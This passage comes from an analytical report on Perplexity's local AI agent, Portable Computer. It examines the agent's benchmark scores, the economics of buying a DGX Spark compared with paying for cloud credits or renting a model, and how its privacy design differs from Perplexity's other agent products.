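Other developers of local agents have been more open than Perplexity. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, describe another harness meant to help small open models complete real tasks. They published its code, both sets of tasks, the full results and a deterministic scorer, along with a transcript of each run in their additional experiments. Those experiments include ablations, which switch off one part of the harness at a time to see how much it contributes. Perplexity's totals don't show whether its lead comes from the skills, the short prompt or the self-checks.

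Perplexity also chose the tasks, wrote the harness and trained PPLX 27B to use it. Even if it kept the benchmark tasks out of training, they may closely resemble the training tasks. That similarity would be reasonable in a product for those jobs, but it would make the 85.4% a poor guide to how the agent would do on unfamiliar work.

Portable Computer scored higher with PPLX 27B than with Qwen but used 30% more tokens, 678,000 compared with 520,000. TechSpot doesn't specify whether these are totals or averages. They are more likely averages per task, because 520,000 tokens split among 53 tasks would be fewer than 10,000 each, too few for much deep research. Most would then be prompt text that the model reread at each step, since a DGX Spark would need three to twelve hours to write that much. The extra tokens probably make each task slower. Perplexity's claim to have used the fewest tokens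 may apply only to plain Qwen, because TechSpot gives no token counts for Pi or Hermes.

### BrowseComp

BrowseComp is a public benchmark from OpenAI with 1,266 questions whose answers are easy to check but hard to find on the web. In one published example, the agent must identify a fictional character who sometimes speaks to the audience, got help from selfless ascetics, and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s. The answer is Plastic Man. A single search is unlikely to find him, so an agent has to list candidates and check each one against the clues.

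*BrowseComp* (2026) is a results page from OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models. In its version of the test, a second model compares the agent's final answer with the correct one and marks it right or wrong, with no partial credit. "1988 to 1996" matches "1988-96", but an answer naming a different person or place is marked wrong.

Portable Computer led Pi by 16.5 points and Hermes by 22.8. Chance is unlikely to explain leads this large. Even if Perplexity used only 100 of the questions, the standard error of the difference from Pi would be about 7 points.

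The search engine may better explain Portable Computer's lead over Pi. OpenRouter kept the model fixed and changed only the engine and the number of searches allowed. With Claude Opus 5 and up to 25 search turns, accuracy was 89.0% with Perplexity's engine, 86.3% with Parallel and 82.2% with Exa. With a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, it was 74.0% with Perplexity and 56.0% with Parallel. That 18-point difference is larger than Portable Computer's lead over Pi.

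The number of searches matters even more. Opus 5 with Perplexity's engine scored 35.8% with one search turn, 66.5% with five and 89.0% with 25. It is unclear which engine Pi and Hermes used in Perplexity's test, or whether all three agents could search equally often. If only Portable Computer had Perplexity's engine, the result would be evidence of good search, and the minimal harness might have contributed little. The result would still matter to customers, because the product includes that engine.

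The model ran locally but had to send its searches to the web, so a high BrowseComp score isn't evidence of what the agent can do without the internet.

### ParseBench-100

ParseBench-100 appears to test document parsing, which means turning pages with tables, columns or charts into text that a program can use. If it has 100 items, as the name suggests, Perplexity must have used partial credit or averaged several runs here too, since none of the three scores corresponds to a whole number of items.

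This is Portable Computer's largest lead, at 30.5 points over Hermes and 51.2 over Pi. Pi is also far behind Hermes here, after beating it on both of the other benchmarks. A difference in the harnesses' tools could produce that pattern, but a general difference in quality wouldn't. Portable Computer has a built-in tool for reading PDFs. A coding agent may have to write its own script to extract the text, and a simple script can jumble a table or return nothing from a scanned page.

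The Qwen model itself seems to be good at reading documents. Its developers report a score of 91.1 on OmniDocBench 1.5, which also tests this skill. The two benchmarks may be quite different, but the model's 13.9% on the other one was very likely caused by a problem with how the documents reached it. For someone with a folder of scanned tax forms, the built-in tool could be a good reason to choose Portable Computer. Someone who already uses Pi might get much of the same benefit by adding a PDF reader.

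### The paid adviser

Perplexity tested cloud escalation on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public benchmark of 89 tasks, such as repairing a program that won't compile. An agent carries out each task by typing commands, and automated checks inspect the result. Perplexity compared Qwen alone, Qwen with Opus 5 available as an adviser for harder steps, and Opus 5 alone.

| Setup | Tasks solved | Estimated cloud cost per task |
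|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B alone | 59.6% | None |
| Qwen with Opus 5 as adviser | 73.0% | $0.415 |
| Opus 5 alone | 82.4% | $0.65 |

The first two scores correspond to 53 and 65 solved tasks out of 89, so the adviser seems to have added 12 and closed more than half of the gap between Qwen and Opus 5. The cloud bill with the adviser was 36% lower than with Opus 5 used throughout.

Whether the adviser is good value depends on what it is compared with. For every 100 tasks, it costs $41.50 and helps Qwen solve 13.4 more than it does alone, or about $3.10 per extra solved task. Switching from the adviser to Opus 5 alone costs another $23.50 and solves 9.4 more tasks, or $2.50 each. These figures exclude the price of the machine and its electricity.

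A user could have matched the adviser setup by choosing at random which tasks to give Opus 5. If 64 of the 100 tasks had gone entirely to Opus 5 and the other 36 had stayed with Qwen, the two models would have solved about 74 tasks for $41.60. The adviser setup solved 73 for almost the same amount. It should have done better, because an agent that asks for help only when it needs it should get the cheapest improvements first and leave the more expensive ones.

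A difference of one task is not statistically meaningful, and the marginal costs are uncertain too. The 13.4-point gain has a standard error of up to 7 points. Each extra task would cost about $6.50 if the true gain were one standard error lower, and about $2 if it were one standard error higher. The figures therefore don't establish that the adviser is worse value than Opus 5 alone, but they give little reason to think that the local model is good at choosing which steps to pay for.

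*AgBench* (2026), an independent study of agents on personal devices, also found that splitting work between a device and the cloud doesn't necessarily cost less than using only the cloud. But its results suggest that designs like Perplexity's, in which a local agent runs the task and requests specific help from the cloud, are worth exploring further.

Privacy is the better argument for the adviser. Random assignment would send 64 whole tasks to the cloud, with all the files they needed, while the adviser receives only the text for particular steps. But the 73.0% score was presumably measured with every request approved immediately, by a person or a script. A user who refuses some requests should expect a lower score.

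### Why Qwen reports a much higher score

Qwen's model card lists a score of 73.0% for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2.1 without an adviser. Perplexity measured 59.6% for the same model on the same version of the benchmark, and 73.0% with Opus 5 as an adviser. The matching 73.0% scores are probably a coincidence, but the 13.4-point gap between the two scores without an adviser needs an explanation.

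Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two companies' results. If they had drawn their tasks separately, the gap would be a little under two standard errors. But they used the same benchmark, and many of its tasks are so easy or so hard that a model gets the same result every time, so repeated runs should vary less than results from separately drawn tasks.

The harness could account for the whole difference in scores. Qwen used Terminus, a simple loop with a shell and tools for reading and writing files. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on Terminal-Bench, describes Terminus as a common baseline for comparing models. Harnesses can change results on this benchmark a great deal. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency*, an account of one developer's training experiment, lists published GPT-5 scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that range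 from 33.9% with Mini-SWE-Agent to 49.6% with OpenAI's Codex. With Terminus, GPT-5 scored 35.2%.

This would be awkward for Perplexity because, if it ran Qwen in its own harness, a plain baseline got better results from the model than software designed for it. One possible reason is that Perplexity's harness summarises long records earlier. It does so before 100,000 tokens, while Terminus by default waits until fewer than 8,000 tokens of the context window remain, which for Qwen could mean after about 250,000 tokens. Perplexity's harness may therefore lose details that Terminus would keep, though only on the longest tasks.

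Reasoning effort and time limits may matter more. Qwen uses maximum reasoning by default, and *General Decision Models* (2026) compares that setting with no reasoning. On 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the model got 56.5% right with reasoning off and 83.0% at the highest setting, but took 26 times as long. The gain was smaller on a test of checking scientific claims, where the score rose from 85.0% to 86.5% and the model took 44 times as long.

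That much reasoning is hard to fit within a time limit on a DGX Spark. At the 21 tokens per second estimated earlier, a 15-minute limit would allow about 19,000 tokens, fewer than Willison's model used to reason about one pelican. A faster server could finish the same reasoning in time. Qwen's model card gives an eight-hour limit for one of its own coding benchmarks but none for Terminal-Bench. If Perplexity used the standard limits on a DGX Spark, or reduced the reasoning to fit within them, it would have failed tasks that Qwen's developers could complete.

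Quantization is another possible explanation, since small errors can build up over a long task. If compression caused one extra fatal mistake every 200 steps, an agent would complete a 40-step task without one about 82% of the time, and a score of 73.0% would fall to 59.7%. That is almost exactly Perplexity's figure, but the error rate is invented, and an agent can often recover from a wrong command. RadixArk's *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4* describes a test of the company's published 4-bit version on 84 of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, with Claude Code as the harness. Because both the harness and the set of tasks differ, the result can't isolate the effect of compression.

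The most likely explanation is a combination of less reasoning, slower hardware and a different harness, with a small effect from quantization. Perplexity could resolve much of the uncertainty by running its version of the model in Terminus with the same settings Qwen used.

The main cause affects the adviser's value. If it is a shortage of time, a user could get many of the 12 extra tasks for free by giving the local model more time, and $0.415 would mostly buy speed. If it is quantization, more time would help less, but a DGX Spark owner could use a higher-precision version of the model. Qwen's own figure would have to be too high for the adviser to be supplying ability that the local model lacks.

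In a discussion attached to Qwen's model page, one user accused the developers of making the scores look good with a reasoning setting that most people wouldn't use, without showing the time and tokens it took. Others replied that the model was simply better, and that Qwen had compared it with Opus 4.6, also at maximum effort. Qwen also leads Opus 4.6 by 61.7% to 53.4% on SWE-bench Pro, an outside test of software engineering, so the published figures contradict another complaint, that it wins only on Alibaba's own benchmarks. However, Qwen's developers ran their side of the SWE-bench Pro comparison themselves.

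### Results from outside Perplexity

Nobody outside Perplexity appears to have published results for Portable Computer on these four benchmarks. The independent evidence is about the Qwen model or local agents in general.

*General Decision Models* includes recent cloud models in its tests. On the MMLU-Pro questions, GPT-6 Luna got 84.5% right with reasoning off, about the same as Qwen's 83.0% at its highest setting, but Qwen took 19 times as long. With reasoning off for both, Luna scored 28 percentage points higher. The comparison depends partly on the servers that ran the models, and exam questions are unlike agent work. Still, the results suggest that the local model can sometimes match a cloud model if the user is willing to wait, but is much weaker when it has to answer quickly.

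The AI cloud company Qubrid reports that Qwen scores 52 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. This result is also for maximum reasoning effort.

*AgBench* found that running an agent's model locally limits the model's size, which lowers the success rate and makes tasks slower. Local agents fell further behind cloud agents when more tasks ran at the same time. A benchmark score from one task at a time may therefore overstate how well each task will go for a buyer who runs several agents at once on a DGX Spark. *AgBench* recommends limiting the number of simultaneous tasks when reliability matters, and testing a local agent on the work it will do.

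### The comparison in December 2026

Perplexity ran its tests in the summer, and the cloud models have changed since. In February, the cloud version of Computer used Claude Opus 4.6 as its orchestrator. By Qwen's figures, the 27B model scores 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, fairly close to Opus 4.6's 78.2%, and 70.7% on Qwen's own office benchmark, CoWorkBench, slightly ahead of Opus 4.6's 68.2%. On those figures, a desktop machine can do roughly what Perplexity's best cloud agent did half a year before the launch. The Terminal-Bench gap would be more than 18 points with Perplexity's score of 59.6% for the 27B model.

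Customers can now choose Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol and set the model's effort level. The AI company Noeri tested both models in *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs*, which it published in November 2026 to promote its own models. On PRBench, a set of finance and law tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% at $0.524 per task on a high-effort setting and 52.1% at $0.133 on low effort. The low setting therefore cost about three quarters less and scored about three points lower. GPT-6.2 Sol cost about six cents or less per task but scored at most 40.2%.

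Perplexity's comparison includes only one cloud price, $0.65 for Opus 5. Noeri's figures come from different tasks, so they can't show what Opus 5.5 would cost on Terminal-Bench. But they suggest that a low-effort cloud model might now be a better alternative to the adviser setup than Opus 5 was in August, at least for people willing to upload their files.

Portable Computer also faces competition from cheaper models. In OpenRouter's BrowseComp tests, DeepSeek V4 Flash with Perplexity's search engine got 77.0% right at less than eight cents per question, compared with Portable Computer's 66.7%. OpenRouter used only 100 questions, so the standard error is about 4 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash was also at a disadvantage because it could read only excerpts from search results, not full pages.

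*WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested 24 models on workplace tasks such as scheduling meetings and updating customer records. It found that the cost of reaching a given completion rate had fallen a hundredfold since 2024, which at a steady pace means halving about every three and a half months. The adviser's price would fall along with Opus's, so it could remain about a third cheaper. But if both prices halved, the saving would shrink from about 24 cents per task to 12.

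*WorkBench Revisited* grades office work more strictly than tests that give partial credit. It compares the final state of the calendar, mailbox and customer records with the correct one, without using a second model to judge the answer. An agent that books the right meeting but emails the wrong person fails the task. The best agent completed 43% of the tasks in 2024, and the best result has roughly doubled since.

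Portable Computer, which runs a 27-billion-parameter model, scored 85.4% on Perplexity's benchmark, but even a much stronger model can score far lower when the work is difficult and the grading strict. Noeri measured 18.5% for Opus 5.5 on a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, which counts a task only if the agent passes it in full. Portable Computer's score therefore doesn't mean that a 27-billion-parameter model can do most office work.

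## What local work costs

Perplexity does not charge separately for Portable Computer, and work done on the device uses no credits. Customers pay for a Perplexity plan, any steps they send to the cloud, and a machine and its electricity. The machine is usually the largest cost for anyone who has to buy one, and its price rose sharply in the months after the launch.

### Plans and credits

Perplexity Pro costs $20 a month and is enough to run Portable Computer. Perplexity Max costs $200 a month, or $167 with annual billing, according to *How I Run Perplexity Computer Daily Without Blowing the Credit Ceiling* (Karo, 2026), a guide by a daily user of the cloud agent.

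Steps that go to the cloud use credits, which Perplexity sells at 100 for a dollar. It publishes typical ranges for whole tasks done by the cloud agent:

| Type of task | Example | Credits | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Summarise an earnings call | 100–350 | $1–$3.50 |
| Complex | Compare competitors' prices and features | 350–950 | $3.50–$9.50 |
| Heavy | Make a pitch deck with market sizing | 875–2,275 | $8.75–$22.75 |
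| Mega | Collect data on competitors and build a dashboard | 2,400–9,800 | $24–$98 |

These ranges are only a rough guide. Elsewhere on the same help page, Perplexity puts light tasks at 15 to 70 credits. Karo reports that a complex run can use 100 to 300 credits, or $1 to $3, which is well below the official range. Perplexity gives no range for a single step that Portable Computer sends to the cloud. In its Terminal-Bench test, the adviser cost about $0.415 per task, which would be 42 credits without a markup.

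Pro includes no monthly credits. New subscribers may get a bonus of 4,000, which expires after 30 days, and after that they have to buy credits to use a cloud model. When credits run out, Perplexity pauses cloud tasks until the user has more. Perplexity doesn't explain whether a local task that needs help from a cloud model would also pause or continue without it.

The Max plan includes 10,000 credits a month, worth $100, and unused credits expire at the end of each billing cycle. That is enough for 10 to 28 complex tasks. Running tasks locally therefore saves a Max subscriber money only after the month's credits run out, or if it lets them move down to Pro, which costs $180 less a month.

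### The price of the machine

The day after the launch, Gangwar (2026) wrote in *Perplexity launches a local AI agent with zero token costs* that "all you need is a $5,000 NVIDIA setup." That price was about right at the time. Nvidia had introduced the DGX Spark at $3,999 and later raised the recommended price to $4,699, while other manufacturers' versions cost about $1,000 more.

*NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (Funk, 2026) reports that Nvidia raised the price of the 128-gigabyte DGX Spark to $6,995 on 2 October. A worldwide rise in memory chip prices caused the increase. Nvidia also announced a 64-gigabyte version, which Dell sells for $4,999. That is more than Nvidia's recommended price for the 128-gigabyte version in September.

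By late November, machines were hard to find even at $6,995. Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) compared prices in manufacturers' American online stores on 28 November. Only Dell had a 128-gigabyte machine with the DGX Spark's GB10 chip in stock, at $7,901. ASUS listed one for $5,999 but had sold out.

The 64-gigabyte version has enough memory for one agent. An 8-bit version of Qwen 3.8 27B with a full context window would leave about 20 gigabytes free, but eight subagents with long contexts wouldn't fit. Funk says this version has all the other features of the larger one, so it should generate text at about the same speed. Buyers should ask Perplexity whether it supports the 64-gigabyte version, because the machine in the launch demonstration was using about 100 gigabytes of memory.

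Another possibility is a PC with RTX Spark, Nvidia's chip for Windows machines. Microsoft sells a desktop with this chip and 128 gigabytes of memory for $5,999.99, and had it in stock in November. In August, HotHardware guessed that Portable Computer would run on RTX Spark laptops once Perplexity added Windows support.

Memory prices affect the cloud as well. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, reports that Nvidia's biggest customers will pay at least that much more for servers from early 2027. But the DGX Spark's recommended price has already risen 49%, and a cloud company can spread a server's cost over many customers. The memory shortage has so far made local work less attractive.

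### How many tasks pay for a DGX Spark

The simplest way to judge the purchase is to divide the machine's price by the price of a cloud task it replaces. The table does this for the lowest and highest prices in Perplexity's range for complex tasks.

| Machine | Price | Tasks at $3.50 each | Tasks at $9.50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark before October | $4,699 | 1,343 | 495 |
| Dell, 64 GB | $4,999 | 1,429 | 527 |
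| DGX Spark since October | $6,995 | 1,999 | 737 |
| Dell, 128 GB, in stock in November | $7,901 | 2,258 | 832 |

If Karo's figures are more typical, the Dell machine would need between 2,634 and 7,901 tasks.

Electricity barely changes these numbers. This assumes that a DGX Spark draws 200 watts while it works and that electricity costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, though many people pay more or less. In *AgBench*, an agent using Qwen 3.8 27B on a PC with an AMD chip and 128 gigabytes of unified memory took 31.4 hours to attempt 60 tasks, or about half an hour each. A task of that length would use about 2 cents of electricity, which adds only a dozen tasks to the highest figure in the table. But a machine that worked around the clock would use about $26 of electricity a month, more than the price of a Pro plan.

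Some of that power goes to tasks that fail. An agent can keep trying for a long time, and *AgBench* allowed two hours per task. *AgentStop* (2026) proposes a supervisor program that ends unpromising runs early. Either the user or the company behind the agent could install it. On a DGX Spark, this would save only a few cents of electricity per run, but the machine could start the next task sooner.

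Failures have a larger effect on the break-even point. On the AMD machine, the local agent completed 31 of the 60 tasks, while an agent using a cloud model completed 47. A local task saves no money if the user has to repeat it in the cloud. If a third of local tasks needed repeating, the Dell machine would have to attempt about 3,400 tasks at $3.50 each to pay for itself, instead of 2,258.

Hardware also wears out or becomes obsolete. The next table assumes that the Dell machine lasts three years and is then worthless, and that a year has 250 working days. The last row is for 90 tasks a day, close to the most that a DGX Spark could complete at the speeds discussed earlier if the tasks are short.

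| Use | Tasks in three years | Hardware cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One task each working day | 750 | $10.53 |
| Ten tasks each working day | 7,500 | $1.05 |
| 90 tasks a day, every day | 98,550 | $0.08 |

For someone with one complex task a day, credits are cheaper than the machine, even at $9.50 a task. At ten tasks a day, the machine costs much less than credits at Perplexity's published rates, but about the same as credits at the low end of Karo's range.

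If the owner could sell the machine for half its price after three years, every figure in the last column would halve. Resale value is unusually hard to predict at the moment. People who paid $4,699 before October own a machine that now costs $6,995 new, but used prices could fall quickly if memory became cheaper.

### How quickly the machine can do the work

The AMD machine in *AgBench* ran about 46 tasks a day. At that rate, a machine that has to do 2,258 tasks to pay for itself would need seven weeks of continuous work. Running eight tasks at once raised the number of successful tasks per day from about 24 to 59 but lowered the share that succeeded from 52% to 37%.

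Tasks that cost hundreds of credits are probably much longer than these. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), which uses data from Perplexity's own products, found that the cloud version of Computer works autonomously for an average of 26 minutes per session. On tasks that every setup in *AgBench* completed, the AMD machine took 15 minutes with its local model and 2 minutes with the cloud model. At the same ratio, a 26-minute cloud session would take more than three hours on the device.

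The machine could then finish only about seven sessions a day, so 2,258 sessions would take more than ten months of nonstop work. A DGX Spark might be faster than the AMD machine, and Perplexity's sessions may spend much of their time on web pages and tools that a local model wouldn't slow down. Even so, a buyer who expects to recover the price in a few weeks needs many short tasks and a way to keep the machine busy at night.

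### With a graphics card already in the PC

Local work is much cheaper for someone who already has an Nvidia card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, because they pay only for the electricity each task uses.

*AgBench* also tested a PC with an RTX 5090, which finished the 60 tasks in 16.7 hours, about half the time the AMD machine took. If the whole PC draws 600 watts, the electricity costs 3 cents per task. The owner therefore saves $3.47 by running a complex task locally instead of spending 350 credits on it in the cloud. Both agents require a Perplexity plan, so its price doesn't affect the comparison.

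The owner can't easily play games or edit video on a card that an agent is using, and gives up the money from selling it. Limited memory also makes it risky to save time by running many tasks at once. When *AgBench* ran eight at a time on the RTX 5090, the number of successes fell from 35 to 12, mostly because the tasks used up their shared cache. A 24-gigabyte card has even less memory, so running one task at a time is probably safer.

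### Renting a model by the token

Credits pay for frontier models, servers and Perplexity's software, so comparing their price with the cost of a machine that runs a 27-billion-parameter model favors the machine. A fairer comparison is with the price of renting a similar model from a cloud provider, which charges by the token.

How quickly a laptop pays for itself depends on which cloud model it replaces. Tunguz (2026) calculated that a $5,000 laptop would do so after 556 million tokens, because Anthropic and OpenAI would charge him about $9 per million. That takes four weeks at his usual 20 million tokens a day. But he was actually renting Kimi K2.5, a cheaper cloud model, so his laptop would have taken longer to pay for itself.

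The comparison between local work and renting depends on how many tokens a task uses. The 520,000 tokens that TechSpot reported for Perplexity's office-work benchmark are probably an average per task. *AgBench* supports that interpretation, since its cloud agent used about 52 million input tokens over 60 tasks, or roughly 870,000 per task.

Most of those tokens are repeated text, which providers cache and charge much less for. In *AgBench*, only 2.1% of the cloud agent's input was new text and, judging by its bill, it wrote about 1.4 million tokens in total. A reasonable split for a 520,000-token task is therefore 490,000 cached input tokens, 10,000 new ones and 20,000 output tokens. This allows for somewhat more output than in *AgBench* because Qwen tends to reason at length.

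*AgBench* used DeepSeek V4 Flash as its cloud model, at September 2026 prices of $0.0028 per million cached input tokens, $0.14 per million new ones and $0.28 per million output tokens. In millions of tokens, the cost of the task is

(0.49 × $0.0028) + (0.01 × $0.14) + (0.02 × $0.28) = $0.0084,

or less than one cent. DeepSeek's model isn't the same as Qwen, but it is a fair substitute. In Tunguz's test, both models' answers scored an average of 8.0 out of 9. DeepSeek also used fewer than half as many tokens as Qwen and finished in 1.1 seconds instead of 7.2.

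At 21 tokens per second, a DGX Spark would need about 16 minutes to write 20,000 tokens. It could finish at most 90 such tasks a day, and fewer if it had to wait for web pages or other tools. At 200 watts, the electricity alone would cost just under one cent per task, slightly more than renting DeepSeek's model. The machine would therefore never pay for itself, and a user who already owned a graphics card would not save money by using it either.

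A provider might charge considerably more than DeepSeek's prices for Qwen 3.8 27B, since it is a dense model. At ten times those prices, the task would cost about 8.4 cents, and doing it locally would save 7.4 cents. The $7,901 machine would then break even after about 106,000 tasks, or more than three years at 90 a day. The result would be similar at DeepSeek's own prices without the discount for repeated text, since the task would cost 7.6 cents.

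The break-even therefore moves from between 832 and 2,258 tasks to more than 100,000, or disappears. This result doesn't depend much on the assumed split of tokens. In *AgBench*, which measured real usage, the 60 tasks cost 76 cents in total with the cloud model on the AMD machine. Running them locally at 200 watts would have used $1.13 of electricity and completed 16 fewer tasks. The cloud agent's tools also used some power on that PC, but for only 8.6 hours instead of 31.4.

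A user who rents a model has to set up a harness, such as Pi, which is free, and loses the tools and connectors that Perplexity provides. Rental prices could also rise. But for work that isn't private, a buyer who only wants to save money has little reason to choose a new DGX Spark over a rented model.

### Research on dividing the work

Some researchers are more optimistic about the economics of local models, especially when a cloud model helps. *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, by Saad-Falcon and Narayan, describes two years of work at Stanford on combining local and cloud models. In their Minions project, a cloud model breaks a question about long documents into small pieces, local models work on the pieces, and the cloud model combines the results. This achieved 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy at less than a fifth of the cost, though GPT-4o is an older OpenAI model.

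Another of their projects measured accuracy per watt on more than a million queries. Local chips were 1.4 to 7.4 times less efficient than cloud chips on the same work. But a system that kept easy queries on the local machine and sent hard ones to the cloud used 60% to 80% less energy, computing and money than one that sent everything to the cloud.

The saving came mainly from using small models for easy queries. A cloud provider could do the same on its own, more efficient chips, so the result supports using smaller models more than buying a machine. The queries were also single questions, not agent tasks with many steps. Saad-Falcon and Narayan say that coding and work in a web browser still favour the cloud.

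In *AgBench*, the design closest to Portable Computer is a local agent that consults a cloud model. On the RTX 5090 machine, it cost 80 cents for 60 tasks, compared with 68 cents for using the cloud model throughout. On the AMD machine, it was cheaper than using only the cloud model, at 67 cents compared with 76.

Consulting a cloud model can cost more than running the whole task in the cloud because the cloud model processes more new text. On the RTX 5090, the consulted model processed less than half as many input tokens as the agent that worked entirely in the cloud, but 8.8% of them were new, compared with 2.1% for the cloud agent, and new tokens cost 50 times as much as cached ones. The consulted model also generated 30% more output. Portable Computer sends only the context for one step, which should keep its requests short, but a user who escalates many steps of one task may lose some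 of the expected saving for the same reason.

### When a local machine is worth buying

Local work saves the most money for people who already own a suitable card and would otherwise spend credits. A business that runs many similar tasks each day through Perplexity's cloud agent can also save money if the local model does them well enough. Sorting invoices or extracting figures from standard forms would suit the local model better than open-ended research. Before buying hardware, the business could run a week's tasks on a borrowed machine and count how many need repeating in the cloud.

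If the local agent could completely replace the cloud agent, a Max subscriber could move down to Pro, and the savings would cover the price of a $7,901 machine in 44 months. A subscriber who keeps Max for its other features would not save this money.

The price of renting hardly matters when data can't leave the building. In *AgBench*, the agent that worked entirely in the cloud exposed 76% of the 527 pieces of sensitive information in the tasks, such as passwords and personal records. The local agent that consulted a cloud model exposed 13% to 22% when it worked on one task at a time, and the fully local agent exposed none. People who must keep their data on site have to compare the machine with doing the work by hand or using simpler software. Spread over three years, the Dell machine costs $219 a month. An accountant whose time is worth $100 an hour would recover that if the agent saved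 a little over two hours a month, after subtracting time spent checking its work.

### Who pays for what

When a task runs in the cloud, Perplexity supplies the computing and recovers the cost through credits. With Portable Computer, the customer supplies the computing and takes on the risks of owning hardware, such as repairs, falling resale prices and the chance that next year's AI models will need more memory.

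Customers also bear more of the loss when a local task fails. Perplexity returns the credits for a cloud task that fails because of an error on its side, but not for one that finishes with a disappointing result. On a local machine, the customer loses the time and electricity in both cases, although the money involved is small.

Perplexity benefits especially when Max subscribers run tasks locally. Their subscription includes 10,000 credits a month, and unused credits expire, so each local task can save Perplexity the expense of providing a service they have already paid for.

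The market research firm IDC (2026) observed in June that no foundation model developer had yet offered a subscription combining local tokens for simple jobs with cloud tokens for hard ones. Portable Computer comes close, although Perplexity doesn't build foundation models and the local half of its offer runs on a free open-weight model. A Pro subscriber who works entirely on the device pays $720 over three years for the harness, Perplexity's retrained model, the connectors and the convenience of a single installation.

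The requirement for Nvidia hardware raises the cost further. GMKtec sells a PC with the AMD chip used in *AgBench*, 128 gigabytes of memory and a two-terabyte drive for $3,649.99, which is $4,251 less than Dell's machine with the same memory and storage. *AgBench* ran Qwen 3.8 27B on that chip with the free Pi harness. This setup would save nearly $5,000 over three years, including the avoided subscription fees, but its owner would have to install, connect and tune everything by hand.

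## How it differs from Perplexity's other agents

People can use Perplexity's agent without an Nvidia machine in four other ways, three of them on a Mac. Perplexity introduced all five options between February and October 2026. In the table below, a handoff means moving part of a task between the cloud and the user's machine.

| Product | Where the orchestrator runs | Where the models run | Where the files are | Who decides on a handoff | What uses credits |
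|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer (February) | Cloud | Cloud | Uploaded, or in connected services | No handoffs | All work |
| Personal Computer (announced March, released April) | Mainly the cloud | Mainly the cloud | On the Mac | No handoffs between models | Probably all model work |
| Portable Computer (August) | Nvidia machine | Nvidia machine, with cloud models on request | On the machine | The agent asks and the user approves | Steps sent to the cloud |
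| Hybrid Compute (September) | Cloud | Cloud and Mac | On the Mac | The orchestrator divides the task, and the user decides about flagged data | Orchestration and other cloud work |
| Local mode for Macs (October) | Mac | Mac, with cloud models on request | On the Mac | The user approves | Steps sent to the cloud |

Where the orchestrator runs matters most for privacy. An orchestrator needs the user's request and at least an outline of the work so far to choose the next step, so a cloud orchestrator receives both.

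### Computer and Personal Computer

Perplexity launched Computer in February for Max subscribers only, but Goldman reported that Pro and Enterprise access would follow within weeks. Computer runs on Perplexity's servers, so it can't open a file on the user's disk unless the user uploads it.

Personal Computer removed that limitation for Mac owners. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity released Personal Computer to all Max subscribers* (2026) reports that Perplexity unveiled it at a developer conference on 11 March and released it in mid-April to Max subscribers and people on a waiting list. Pro and Enterprise users got access on 7 May, along with a new Mac app. MacRumors' *Perplexity's New Mac App Brings Personal Computer to Pro Users* (2026) lists sorting a messy downloads folder among its uses. Any Mac with macOS 14 or later could run it, because Perplexity's servers handled the demanding work.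 Perplexity recommended a Mac mini only because people can leave one running all day.

Perplexity described Personal Computer for Mac as "elegantly hybridizing the local and server environments", according to Thurrott's *Perplexity Releases Personal Computer for Mac*. At that point, "hybrid" meant that the files were on the Mac and the models were mostly in the cloud. To sort a downloads folder, a cloud model would need at least the file names, and also the contents if the names were uninformative. By June, Perplexity was using the word for a planned system whose models would run both locally and in the cloud.

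### Down from the cloud or up from the device

Hybrid Compute and Portable Computer both combine local and cloud models, but they differ in which model receives the task first. With Hybrid Compute, a frontier model in the cloud receives the task and breaks it into parts. It keeps web research, long-range planning and heavy reasoning in the cloud, and gives work on private files to a subagent on the Mac. Portable Computer starts with a local model and asks the user before sending a hard step to the cloud. MacStories' *Perplexity Introduces ‘Hybrid Compute’ for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs* likewise describes the two products as approaches from different directions.

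The direction of a handoff affects how much context it can include. When the cloud orchestrator hands a step to the Mac, it can send everything it has, since all of it is allowed on the user's own machine. Perplexity told Nuñez that Hybrid Compute can pass the confidential parts of a task to the Mac without restarting the job or losing context. Portable Computer can't send everything to the cloud without defeating its purpose, so its cloud adviser has to work from an extract.

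Hybrid Compute has a similar problem after the Mac finishes its part. The cloud orchestrator may need the results to continue, but those results come from the private files.

### One task in both products

In one of Perplexity's demonstrations of Hybrid Compute, the founder of a pottery shop used her iPhone to request a marketing analysis while riding in an Uber. She might have wanted to know, for example, whether she could charge more for her mugs. The analysis drew on customer interviews and revenue data on a Mac at her studio, and on competitors' public prices.

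Hybrid Compute sends her question to the orchestrator in the cloud, so Perplexity's servers receive the information that she is thinking of raising her prices before the Mac opens any files. The orchestrator asks for permission to reach the Mac, then divides the job. Cloud models collect the competitors' prices while the subagent on the Mac reads the interviews and the accounts. Perplexity's Jon Staff said of such local work that "none of those tokens go to the cloud".

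Nuñez doesn't report where the agent then combines the two halves. If the cloud orchestrator writes the recommendation, it needs at least a summary of what the subagent found, perhaps that mugs bring in 60% of revenue and that most customers consider them cheap. That summary contains no names or account numbers, so the Privacy Gate might let it through without prompting her. The interviews would stay in the studio, but Perplexity's servers would receive the business information a rival would most want.

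The agent could instead combine the halves on the Mac, using competitors' prices sent from the cloud. The recommendation would still have to leave the studio to reach her phone, and it is unclear whether Perplexity's servers could read it on the way.

With Portable Computer, she would enter the same question on a DGX Spark, and the question would stay on that machine. The local model would plan the job and read the interviews and accounts. It would still need to search the web for competitors' prices, so a query such as "handmade stoneware mug price" would leave the machine, but that query would reveal little about her shop.

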